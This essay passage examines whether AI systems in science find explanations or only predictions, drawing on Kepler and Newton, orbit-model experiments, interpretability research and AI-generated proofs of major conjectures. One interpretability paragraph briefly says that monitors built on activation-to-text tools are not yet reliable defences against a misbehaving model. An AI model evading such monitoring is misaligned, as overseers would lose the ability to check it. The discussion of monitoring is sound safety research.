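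### How much weight the precedent can bear

Historians can't test whether the Industrial Revolution would have fizzled out without the Enlightenment. The best evidence that it would have is that earlier bursts of invention did, but Europe before 1700 also had fewer researchers, worse communications and weaker property rights, any of which could have slowed improvement.

Still, if AI keeps finding better designs in a field while nobody, human or machine, learns why they are better, the history of engines and drugs suggests that the gains in that field will shrink. The largest improvements, which need a new kind of design, would mostly go unfound. The patent studies suggest that this danger is greatest where the parts of a system interact strongly. They do in living cells, so the danger is especially relevant to biology and medicine, where people hope for the most from AI.

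The precedent is a poor guide to how soon this would happen. Builders kept improving steam engines for about a century before Carnot published his theory, so trial and error can produce useful improvements for a long time without theory. But AI could run a century's worth of trials in a few years, and the easy improvements would run out that much sooner. The early signs would resemble the fifteenth century as Mokyr describes it, with a few spectacular inventions followed by smaller and smaller improvements to them, even as the number of trials kept rising.

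## Whether AI finds explanations or only predictions

If gains from AI shrink wherever neither people nor machines learn why the better designs work, it matters whether an AI that predicts well has also found an explanation. Planetary astronomy is a good test case because astronomers predicted the planets' positions for about 1,500 years before anyone could explain their orbits, and researchers have since trained AI models on the same problem.

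### From Ptolemy to Newton

In the second century, Ptolemy described each planet as moving on a small circle, called an epicycle, whose centre moves on a larger circle around the Earth. The model predicted the planets' positions well, and later astronomers kept adjusting it. In 1543 Nicolaus Copernicus put the Sun in the middle instead. His theory was no more accurate than Ptolemy's. Terence Tao, in his interview with Patel, calls it much less accurate but a lot simpler, though historians dispute whether it was simpler. Copernicus used one motion of the Earth to explain why all the planets sometimes seem to move backwards, but he still built orbits out of circles, so he needed epicycles too.

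There was also evidence against a moving Earth. If the Earth moved, nearby stars should seem to shift against distant ones over a year, but nobody could see this. The Greeks had raised the same objection to Aristarchus, who proposed a similar theory in the third century BC. The correct reply, that the stars are too far away for the shift to be visible, must have sounded like an excuse, and astronomers did not measure the shift until 1838. So in 1550, neither accuracy nor the number of circles gave astronomers a clear reason to choose the right theory.

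Johannes Kepler also started with a wrong idea, that the five regular solids, such as the cube, fit exactly between the spheres of the six known planets. To test it he needed the observations of Tycho Brahe, which were ten times more precise than any before them. They disagreed with his theory by about 10%. After years of work he found that planets move in ellipses, and that a line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. About ten years later he found a third law,

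T² = a³

where T is the time a planet takes to go round the Sun, in years, and a is its average distance, in units of the Earth's distance. For Mars, a is 1.524 and T is 1.881. Both 1.524³ and 1.881² are about 3.54.

Kepler could not explain why this was so. Isaac Newton could, and for a circular orbit the main step takes only a few lines. A planet at distance r travels 2πr in time T, so its speed is v = 2πr/T. To stay on the circle, it has to accelerate towards the Sun at v²/r, which equals 4π²r/T². Kepler's third law makes T² equal to k·r³, where k is a constant that depends on the units. Substituting this gives

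acceleration = 4π²r / (k·r³) = (4π²/k) · 1/r²

The Sun's pull therefore weakens with the square of the distance, and Mars accelerates towards the Sun at about 43% of the Earth's rate.

Newton combined this with his laws of motion and assumed that all matter attracts all other matter. His theory then covered much that Kepler's laws did not:

- Falling objects and the Moon. The Moon is 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as an apple on a tree, so its acceleration should be 3,600 times smaller than the apple's 9.8 metres per second squared. That is 0.0027, which matches the Moon's orbit.
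- The tides, which the Moon and Sun cause by pulling on the oceans.
- The paths of comets, including ones that never return.
- The masses of planets that have moons, relative to the Sun's.
- Small departures from Kepler's own laws, which happen because planets also pull on one another.

### Two rules for six planets

The Titius–Bode rule, or Bode's law, which Tao calls a numerical fluke, also began with the same six planets. It puts Mercury at 0.4 times the Earth's distance from the Sun and the others at

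0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ

with n equal to 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars and so on, skipping 3, where there was no known planet. The table compares it with the distances that Kepler's third law gives from each body's period.

| Body | Actual distance | Titius–Bode rule | Kepler's third law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.39 | 0.4 | 0.39 |
| Venus | 0.72 | 0.7 | 0.72 |
| Earth | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
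| Mars | 1.52 | 1.6 | 1.52 |
| Ceres (found 1801) | 2.77 | 2.8 | 2.77 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 5.2 | 5.20 |
| Saturn | 9.54 | 10.0 | 9.54 |
| Uranus (found 1781) | 19.2 | 19.6 | 19.2 |
| Neptune (found 1846) | 30.1 | 38.8 | 30.1 |

Kepler's law fitted more closely from the start, but Tao thinks Kepler was lucky, because six data points are too few to be reliable. Once Newton had derived the law from gravity, astronomers had a reason to expect it to hold for any new planet, which they lacked for the Titius–Bode rule. Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's theory to work out where an unknown planet should be from irregularities in the motion of Uranus, and observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that place.

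Patel compares Kepler to a language model running at a high temperature, which makes its choices more random. Kepler spent about twenty years trying one relation after another, and published his third law almost as an aside in a book about the musical harmonies of the planets. Patel argues that random guesses can find real regularities if they can be checked against good data, and that somebody can later build a deep theory on what they find. Millions of AIs could do this in every field at once.

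Tao agrees that Kepler must have gone through many ideas, but replies that guesses are worth little without an equal amount of checking. He thinks people should celebrate Brahe as well as Kepler, because Kepler could not have succeeded without the extra decimal place of precision in Brahe's data. He also notes that scientists often make progress by dropping an assumption. People used to believe that objects naturally come to rest, which made a moving Earth seem absurd. A program that searches for formulas connecting distances and periods could find Kepler's third law, but it would never come across that assumption, which isn't in the data.

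### A model that predicted orbits without learning gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether an AI model that learned to predict orbits, as Kepler did, would also find Newton's explanation for them by itself. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. The model learned to predict the next positions of the planets and their sun using only their earlier positions, given at regular intervals. Its predictions were almost perfect, even for solar systems it had never seen.

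Vafa and colleagues tested what the model had learned by looking at how it extrapolated from small amounts of new data. A physicist who knows Newton's laws needs only a few examples of the forces on a planet to work out the rest. The researchers made 100 small data sets in which the right answers depended on the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, the quantities that matter in Newton's mechanics. They trained the model a little further on each data set and examined its answers for inputs outside it. If the model had learned to rely on those quantities, it should have treated similar situations alike. Instead it often gave similar answers for very different situations and different answers for similar ones.

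They then gave the model 1% of the true gravitational forces in our own solar system, and it predicted the others poorly. Finally, they trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a formula-finding program to work out the law its predictions implied. The true force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the program produced cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. It found a different formula for each of five samples, and none was right. The program found Newton's law every time when they applied it to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

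Models trained on the board game Othello showed a similar pattern, learning only as much about the board as the task required. They nearly always proposed legal moves, but their reconstructions of the board were often wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged.

The experiment has limits. The model was small, with 109 million parameters. A planet's mass affects the force on it but has very little effect on its path, so a model given only paths has little chance of learning the masses, which the comparison model was given. This makes the test of the force law harder than it looks, though it does not explain why distance was missing from three of the five formulas. The simulated planets also did not pull on one another, so Kepler's laws described their orbits almost exactly, and the data contained no departures from those laws that only gravity could explain.

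Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found another reason for the failure. Vafa and colleagues had cut each axis of the map into 7,000 strips and given each strip its own arbitrary label, so the model started with no information about which strips were neighbours. Even after training, it captured only roughly which strips were close together, so it could not learn a law that depends on distance.

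Liu and colleagues gave their model ordinary coordinates instead, in a simpler simulation with one planet and a fixed sun. They also added some noise during training so that small errors would not build up. When the model could see the last 100 positions, it behaved like Kepler. The dimensions of the ellipse were easy to read from its internal activity, and the force was less clear. When it could see only the last two, it behaved like Newton, and the force was there almost exactly. Two positions are enough because, over a short time Δt,

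next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

so the acceleration is the only thing left to learn.

This result is encouraging because a small change to a general-purpose model was enough to make it represent gravity. But the researchers knew which change to try because they already knew Newton's laws. The Kepler-like model made more accurate long-range predictions, since noise in one or two positions affected it less. A developer choosing by accuracy would therefore have rejected the model that had learned about force. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based model would do better in situations far outside its training.

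### The kind of knowledge a prediction model holds

In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) argue that AI in physics has repeated the history of physics in reverse. Early programs looked for equations, as Kepler did, while the best-known recent systems predict very accurately without producing any. They compare these recent systems to the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek geared device that could predict eclipses. They blame developers' choices and incentives for this reversal, not any law of how AI must develop.

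The comparison is misleading for weather models, because physicists already know the equations that govern moving air. Google DeepMind's GraphCast learned from past weather to forecast without solving those equations. The news agency AFP reported in November 2026 that the company's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts as good, on average, as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. Such a model replaces a slow calculation, but scientists still have the theory for questions that records of the Earth's weather don't cover. For example, they can change one number in the equations to work out what storms would be like on a planet that turned twice as fast.

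AlphaFold is closer to ancient astronomy. It reliably predicts which shapes amino acid sequences produce, including for proteins not in its training data. But biologists can't extract from it a short explanation of why a protein folds as it does, and nobody knows whether one exists. Physics has simple laws partly because many things can be studied one scale at a time. An astronomer can calculate a planet's orbit without knowing what its rocks are made of. In chemistry and biology, effects at different scales often can't be separated, and Shalyt and colleagues accept that accurate prediction may then be the best anyone can hope for.

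So a missing explanation sometimes means that a theory is unfinished and sometimes that the subject is irreducibly complicated, and there is no general way to tell which. Shalyt and colleagues also cite the philosopher Mario Bunge, who argued that a theory connecting only inputs and outputs gives critics no "conceptual handles." Developers can retrain a prediction model that fails, but Newton's theory gave physicists definite claims to doubt when its results for Mercury's orbit were slightly wrong. Albert Einstein eventually replaced those claims.

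### Programs that write equations

Some AI systems do produce laws that a person can read. One of the earliest, BACON, rediscovered Kepler's third law with two simple rules. If two quantities rise together, it looks at their ratio. If one rises while the other falls, it looks at their product. Distance (D) and period (T) rise together, so the program calculates D/T. This falls as D rises, so it multiplies the two to get D²/T. That rises while D/T falls, so it multiplies again and gets D³/T², which is the same for every planet:

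| Planet | D/T | D²/T | D³/T² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

Later programs search among far more formulas, usually preferring short ones that fit the data well. BBC Science Focus' *would a modern computer be able to derive the equation emc2* describes a 2009 system at Cornell University that learned Newton's second law and the conservation of momentum from a swinging pendulum. In 2018 an "AI physicist" at MIT worked out the laws of several simulated worlds from a bouncing ball, and could combine separate laws into more general ones. Another system, AI Feynman, recovered equations that appear in Richard Feynman's physics lectures. These were all rediscoveries, but researchers have also used the method to find a new candidate formula that estimates the concentration of dark matter from the mass of nearby cosmic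 structures.

The main weakness is that people usually choose the quantities. BACON received a table of distances and periods, which astronomers had already learned to measure. Newton also needed the ideas of force and mass to get from Kepler's laws to gravity. Vafa and colleagues mention a neural network that did recover the law of gravity from orbits, but its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it.

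Physicists are also automating the search for deeper theories. Given the particles and forces that appear at low energies, a program looks for high-energy theories that would produce them. These theories are candidate mechanisms with testable consequences. But the program searches among kinds of theory that people have already defined. Shalyt and colleagues divide discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations, and new principles or mathematical frameworks such as calculus. They find AI examples of the first two but none of the third.

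Mathematics offers some of the best evidence that AI can do more than fit data. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The proof combined techniques from two fields. The science journalist 张 (2026) reports in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* that Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on the orbit experiment, regards the proof as real conceptual progress. The model introduced small new abstractions, although it still relied on ideas from the existing literature. Anthropic's Fable later found a counterexample to another famous problem, the Jacobian conjecture. The construction was hard to follow at first, but researchers worked backwards from it to a more general geometric explanation. An AI can therefore help researchers find an explanation even when it doesn't supply one itself, if its answer is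 precise enough for them to analyse.

### Reading theories out of trained networks

A network that predicts well may contain a theory that its predictions don't reveal. Researchers have tried several ways to find out what is inside. Liu and colleagues used a probe, which checks whether some simple combination of the network's internal numbers matches a known quantity, such as force. They acknowledge that the person using a probe has to know what to look for. In 1600 nobody could have probed a network for gravitational force, because nobody had the concept.

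A more ambitious approach is to break the whole network down into understandable components and describe how they work together. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to do this with its models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, a December post, says the team has moved away from this goal over the past year. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to get, and the team now prioritizes work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Smith, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, says Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change.

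Lindsey is more positive about translating a model's internal activity into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one system for doing this. One part of the system describes the activity in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from the description, so a description that leaves out too much scores poorly. Anthropic is already building monitors on such tools, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence against a misbehaving model.

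Other researchers think full understanding is closer than it seemed. Many had given up on studying individual neurons, the network's basic units, because each seemed to do several unrelated jobs. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that much of this confusion came from fixable faults in older networks and from weak tools, though he calls his conclusion a working hypothesis. In the last layer of one older model, almost no neurons made sense, but after ordinary design improvements, 99 to 100% of them do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that people can briefly describe neurons in language models and predict when they will fire. Both works come from Goodfire, an interpretability company.

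Even if these methods fully explained a network, scientists would still have to explain the phenomenon it predicts. Someone could understand how every gear in the Antikythera mechanism works without learning anything about gravity. If AlphaFold has learned a short set of rules about folding, researchers may eventually be able to extract them. But it may have learned many separate regularities, as the orbit model seems to have done, in which case an accurate description of the network will be almost as complicated as the network itself.

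### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis has proposed a test in which an AI with a knowledge cut-off of 1911 has to arrive at general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. He set that cut-off at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and would count success as a sign of artificial general intelligence, Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports.

General relativity is a hard case because Einstein had so little data to work from. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, uses it to distinguish three kinds of reasoning. Induction finds a rule from many examples, deduction works out what follows from a rule, and abduction invents a new hypothesis to explain something puzzling. Zahavy, who works at Hassabis's company, argues that language models are good at induction and increasingly good at deduction but can't invent new first principles. This is a position paper built around one case, and it doesn't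 prove that language models could never do so.

Training may also discourage that leap. Shalyt and colleagues argue that developers train language models to give answers that look sensible to most experts, and that revolutionary ideas look wrong to those experts. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, thought light travelled through an invisible medium called the ether. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley found no sign that the Earth was moving through it. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that many physicists kept the ether anyway. Hendrik Lorentz proposed that moving objects shrink just enough to hide the ether's effects. In 1905 Einstein instead built his special theory of relativity from different principles. A model trained to imitate the physics journals of 1900 would probably have given an explanation like Lorentz's.

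Researchers have begun to build such historical models. According to 张, who summarises a report in *Nature*, Michael Hla trained one called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and tried to get it to produce quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. He gave it descriptions of experiments, such as those on the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. One of the model's answers described light as breaking up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. Hla also gave it a thought experiment in which a person in a closed lift can't tell whether gravity is pulling them down or the lift is accelerating upwards. The model mostly failed, producing sentences that sounded like old physics but didn't connect the ideas.

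In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present a larger model trained on text from before 1931. That cutoff is too late to test whether a model could discover relativity, but they hope to see whether such models can anticipate later inventions, such as the helicopter and the photocopier. Given a few examples, versions of the model could write some correct programs in Python, which was created decades after the cutoff. Levine and colleagues say that historical models cannot have seen the answers in advance, but this is hard to guarantee because old documents sometimes carry the wrong date. 张 reports that the model could answer some questions about the 1950s.

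In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues avoid the need for old text by rewriting known discoveries as puzzles without the field's technical terms. But a modern model may still recognise the idea behind the puzzle.

Failures so far are weak evidence about the strongest AI systems, because there is far less text from before 1911 than on today's internet, and a model trained on so little will be weak at everything. A success would also need careful interpretation. By 1911 Einstein had already published special relativity and the idea behind the lift, so the training data would contain the beginning of the answer. Whoever writes the prompt can also give away a lot by choosing which puzzles to include, since choosing to think about the lift was a large part of Einstein's achievement.

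Shalyt and colleagues also suggest testing AI in artificial worlds with hidden laws, where knowledge of later discoveries can't leak in and researchers can generate as much data as they want. If AI systems learned to find simple theories there and could rediscover relativity, but still produced no new theories of the real world, the problem might lie in physics itself. The remaining theories could be too complicated for anyone to find or too expensive to test.

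## Whether science can advance on results people do not understand

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, used one of the company's AI models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which many mathematicians considered the most important open problem in their field. The proof is 17 million lines of code. Computer programs have checked all of it, but mathematicians are still trying to find out how it works. So science can gain results before anyone understands them. It's less clear whether science can keep advancing that way, partly because people who say that it needs understanding can mean three different things.

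Some people think understanding is the goal of science. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly without giving reasons. They think people should use its answers, but also that a world relying on it would have lost something science exists to provide. Even if they are right, their argument concerns what we should count as progress, not how quickly the answers arrive.

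Others mean that people have to understand existing results to make new discoveries. This claim does bear on the rate of progress, because if it's true, new discoveries will become rarer as results that nobody understands accumulate.

It's also possible that science needs understanding but machines could supply it. This alone does not imply faster or slower progress, but it would mean that people could lose their own understanding without holding science back.

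Mathematicians use the word "understanding" freely. One wrote in Boston Review that "understand" appears in the abstracts of nine out of ten grant proposals from the writer's department. The same mathematician found the word hard to define without retreating "into poetry". The rate of progress depends on whether someone can put an explanation to use.

### Thurston and the field that emptied

In his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*, Thurston argued that mathematicians succeed when they help people think more clearly about mathematics, not when they produce more theorems. One of his examples was the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a computer in 1976. They showed that every map must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of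 regions, and that none of these could occur in the smallest map needing a fifth colour, so no such map exists.

The proof of the four-colour theorem caused a long controversy. Thurston thought the controversy had little to do with doubts about whether the proof was correct. He thought mathematicians wanted to know why four colours are enough, which checking one arrangement after another didn't tell them. He compared this to printing out the first 10,000 prime numbers and then realising that a list of answers wasn't what one wanted.

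The four-colour theorem shows that mathematicians value understanding for its own sake, but Thurston's early career is better evidence that they also need it to make discoveries. He began with foliations, which divide a space into layers, a little like the pages of a book. He quickly proved several major theorems, including one on which spaces can have a foliation. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising one another to avoid the field because Thurston was "cleaning it out", and graduate students stopped studying it.

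Thurston said plenty of interesting and approachable questions remained. He blamed the departures on two other things. His papers relied on background he hadn't explained, so newcomers found them very hard to read. Other mathematicians also wanted to understand the subject for themselves and get credit for theorems, but his results had left them less chance to do either. He believed that important work in neighbouring fields would have gone much faster if people had stayed.

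He took a different approach when he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, sending notes on his ways of thinking to about 1,200 people, many of whom ran seminars on them. Some groups still needed three weeks to work out the details of a single section. At a workshop in 1980, he could explain parts of one proof to topologists in two minutes, but specialists in analysis needed an hour's lecture before they could begin to follow.

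This account rests on Thurston's memory of two fields, and he had a reason to defend his approach. As *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out, he was replying to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticised him for announcing a great insight without publishing a full proof. In *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, they answered that a mathematician of his "extraordinary power" should be careful about generalising from his own experience. But AI has now recreated the conditions he described in foliations, with results arriving faster than other people can absorb them, often in a form that is hard to read.

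### Proofs that came before their explanations

In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) call a proof logical if a machine could check that each step follows, and intelligible if it gives mathematicians ideas they can grasp, share and use. The two properties used to go together, because nobody could write a very complicated logical proof without first having some of the ideas. AI can now produce logical proofs that aren't intelligible.

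On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. According to the Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics, about 45% of the manuscripts came with code that let a computer check the proof. In *This is normal bad work*, Huiberts (2026) argued that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain which steps are new and which were already known. She accused OpenAI of neglecting that duty and of failing to credit earlier ideas properly.

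A committee of outside experts made a similar criticism of OpenAI's next major result. Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. In late October, the company released a computer-checked proof that a pure form of the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, which was half of a famous prize problem. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and their three colleagues accepted the proof but said that it did not properly credit the earlier human work it rests on. Credit is partly a matter of fairness, but it also helps readers understand a proof, because citations show where an idea came from and where somebody has explained it.

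The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which begins as a simple sum:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Leonhard Euler found that this sum equals a product with one factor for each prime number, so the function carries information about how the primes are distributed. Bernhard Riemann extended it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. He proposed that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function equals zero only where the real part of s is exactly ½. This would mean that the primes are spread out about as regularly as they could be.

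Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. He also tried to produce a version in ordinary mathematical writing. Romero reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) that this version ran to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Reading it at 20 pages a day would take 34 years.

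Other people began mapping the code at once. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas, divides the argument into 14 components. In simplified form, it goes like this:

1. Suppose the function had a zero to the right of Riemann's line, with a real part of 0.7. Then certain sums over the primes up to x would keep rising to about x^0.7.
2. The proof shows that these sums stay below roughly x^0.5 throughout some very long stretches, each running from a number Y to Y^1.5. If we ignore constants, the limit at x = 10^20 is about 10^10, while the zero would push the sums to about 10^14, which is 10,000 times higher.
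3. So there can be no such zero. The zeros are symmetrical about the line, so there are none to the left of it either.

Mathematicians understand how to get from the limit to the zeros. The hard part is proving the limit, which takes tools from several advanced areas of number theory. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) expected mathematicians to need some time to digest this proof.

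When Andrew Wiles announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, Thurston noted that experts soon believed it because of its main ideas, long before anyone could check the details. They were right, although Wiles needed about another year to repair a gap. The Riemann hypothesis reversed this usual order, since programs had checked the details within a day and people then had to look for the ideas.

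### What mathematicians have learned

Romero collects very different reactions to the Riemann proof. The number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł said that mathematics is about asking "why?" and that the proof "doesn't answer it at all". James Maynard, who won a Fields Medal for his work on primes, thought it could become one of the greatest results in mathematics once people properly understand it.

Mathematicians had assumed the Riemann hypothesis for decades, so knowing that it is true mostly lets them remove that condition from theorems they already had. Most new discoveries would have to come from the methods in the proof, which people can't use until somebody explains them. In this case, at least, human mathematicians need understanding to make further progress.

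Mathematicians have already learned more from some other AI proofs. OpenAI's October manuscripts included a proof of a weaker statement called the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that the zeros stay at least some fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), experts understood the proof within two weeks. It combined old concepts in a way nobody had noticed, although they had expected such a proof to need new ones. Some of the techniques came from Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn, who were among those trying to understand it.

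People have also built on AI's results. An OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May, and mathematicians took only a week to adapt its main technique and disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

Research on fluids is a more mixed example. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether the equations for a moving fluid can break down, with some quantity becoming infinite in a finite time. On 3 September Tao (2026) warned that an AI solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. The answer would have little practical use, since engineers and weather forecasters already simulate fluids well. The problem was valuable for what people would learn while trying to solve it. Five days later OpenAI announced a solution for the Navier–Stokes equations, which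 describe fluids with friction. De Toffoli and Duede thought it was unclear whether the announcement had given mathematicians anything beyond an answer.

But Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released related results that same day, after spending weeks putting arguments with a lot of AI input into an acceptable form. Buckmaster explained some of the main ideas to Tao over the phone. He and Alpöge add finer and finer ripples to a flow, and the larger motion amplifies each set until that set takes over. In November, with Matei Coiculescu, they published a readable proof of a stronger result for fluids without friction. So people who know the field well can recover the ideas in an AI-assisted proof if they are willing to do the work.

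These are some of the most famous problems in mathematics, and they attract the best readers. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December for a talk on the proof. Few specialists are likely to spend two weeks on each of the several hundred less famous results that OpenAI released in October.

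### Who will be left to explain them

Explaining AI's results takes trained people, and some are thinking of leaving. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all of them answered before OpenAI released its October manuscripts.

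This resembles the start of what happened in foliations, but on a much larger scale. The survey records what people expected, though, not what they did. By contrast, Avigad (2026), in *The Future of Mathematics*, found the responses on mathematicians' blogs generally positive, even though the writers knew that their working lives would change. It is easier for established professors to be hopeful than for students who still need to find a job.

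People who stay may learn less if AI does the work that used to train them. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested this at Anthropic in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them knew. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant for the tasks, and then everyone took a quiz without AI. Those who had the assistant scored 50% on average, against 67% for the others. They also finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

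The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which is a worrying skill to lose if people are supposed to check AI's work. But scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Those who let it write the code or fix their mistakes typically scored below 40%, while those who asked it to explain things scored 65% or more. Shen and Tamkin did not assign people to these ways of working, so the more curious programmers may have chosen the better ones.

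The experiment covered a single session with programmers, so it doesn't show that scientists lose skills they have spent years acquiring. It is better evidence about beginners such as graduate students, who also learn by struggling with problems. They might finish a project with AI's help without learning how to do the next one. The knowledge-collapse model of Acemoglu and colleagues describes what could follow if a whole community relied on AI in this way.

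### The case for doing without human understanding

Scientists have long used things they don't understand. Heidari and Mohseni mention that doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without fully knowing how they work, that few physicists could derive the results their instruments depend on, and that few researchers could do by hand what their statistical software does. As a student, the mathematician William Thurston learned to use theorems whose proofs he hadn't read. Some of those proofs had perhaps never been written down.

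Thurston trusted those theorems because he could ask people who would either explain them or send him to somebody who could. Heidari and Mohseni think this is the main difference between relying on an expert and relying on AI. No scientist has to understand everything, but the community as a whole should be able to explain its results and challenge them. On this view, a proof that no person understands differs from a specialist's proof because nobody can explain it to the rest of the community.

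People can also ask an AI more questions than most experts would have the patience to answer. Dunn Lab's *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (2026) is an interactive website that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 made for the biologist Casey Dunn eight days after Alpöge released his proof. It starts from the sum above and lets readers move a slider to see how the total changes. But it's easier to explain what a theorem means than why it's true, and Alpöge's 250,000 pages suggest that AI could not yet explain why this one is true. If AI learns to do that, human understanding could catch up quickly.

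AI systems might not need to wait for people to understand a result before building on it. The Riemann proof contains 175,187 modules of code, and later parts of such a proof depend on earlier ones. Nobody had read and understood all the modules, so an AI must have been building on intermediate results that people had not understood. This is evidence against the idea that people must understand each discovery before it can lead to another.

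This is still evidence from a single project with a fixed goal, in a field where a computer can check each step. The proof also started from Mathlib, a library of mathematics that people have spent years organising, and used theories people had developed. Nobody has yet seen AI systems open up a field, choose its questions and build on their own results for many years. If they can, science could speed up even as human understanding falls behind.

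Insisting on understanding could slow discovery. Heidari and Mohseni accept that time and money spent explaining results that already work can't go towards finding new ones. They would let doctors use a drug that had passed its trials. They would also record it as verified but not yet understood, and give priority to explaining it. That seems reasonable for medicine, where patients can die because of a delay. Such records would also give researchers a list of gaps in their understanding, some of which may lead to new discoveries.

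### Who would notice a wrong turn

Computers can catch most errors in a formal proof, but the checking programs have errors too. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a bug that made the proof checker Lean accept a bogus proof short enough to fit in a screenshot. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it.

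The people who checked the Riemann proof two months later took precautions against this kind of failure. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they exported the proof into a form that couldn't run hidden code, then tested it with several checkers written in different programming languages. Two of these checkers have been formally proved, based on standard set theory, to be unable to accept a false proof. An undetected error is therefore very unlikely.

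A proof checker can't tell whether a theorem means what its author intended. If somebody carelessly defined "prime" to include every odd number, a program could easily prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which is one of the oldest open problems in number theory. The proof would be valid, and only someone who knew what a prime is would object. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had already examined the statement in Mathlib, and the volunteers confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. It would be much harder for people to check what a theorem means in a new field where an AI had invented the definitions as well as the proofs.

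People also miss errors. Quanta Magazine reports that AI found a mathematical object that an influential 1996 paper had said could not exist. Mathematicians now think the paper was wrong, and it may have discouraged them from looking for the object for thirty years. So the best protection is to use checkers, whether people or different AI systems, that don't all tend to miss the same errors.

In the experimental sciences, testing provides some of this protection. A clinical trial can show that a drug doesn't work even if nobody understands the drug, just as researchers found that the navy's lime juice was useless by testing it on guinea pigs. But a failed test doesn't show what went wrong, and if people can no longer find the cause, they will have to trust the AI's own diagnosis.

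## Whether science was already slowing, and why

Many people on both sides of the argument about AI think science was slowing before AI arrived, but they draw opposite conclusions because they disagree about the cause. If new scientists have too much to learn, an AI trained on the whole literature should help. If scientists already publish more papers than anyone can absorb, an AI that writes more of them will slow science further. The slowdown can therefore help us predict AI's effect only if we know that it happened and why.

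### More researchers for the same growth

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much progress researchers get for their effort. Their basic definition is

research productivity = growth rate of a technology / effective number of researchers

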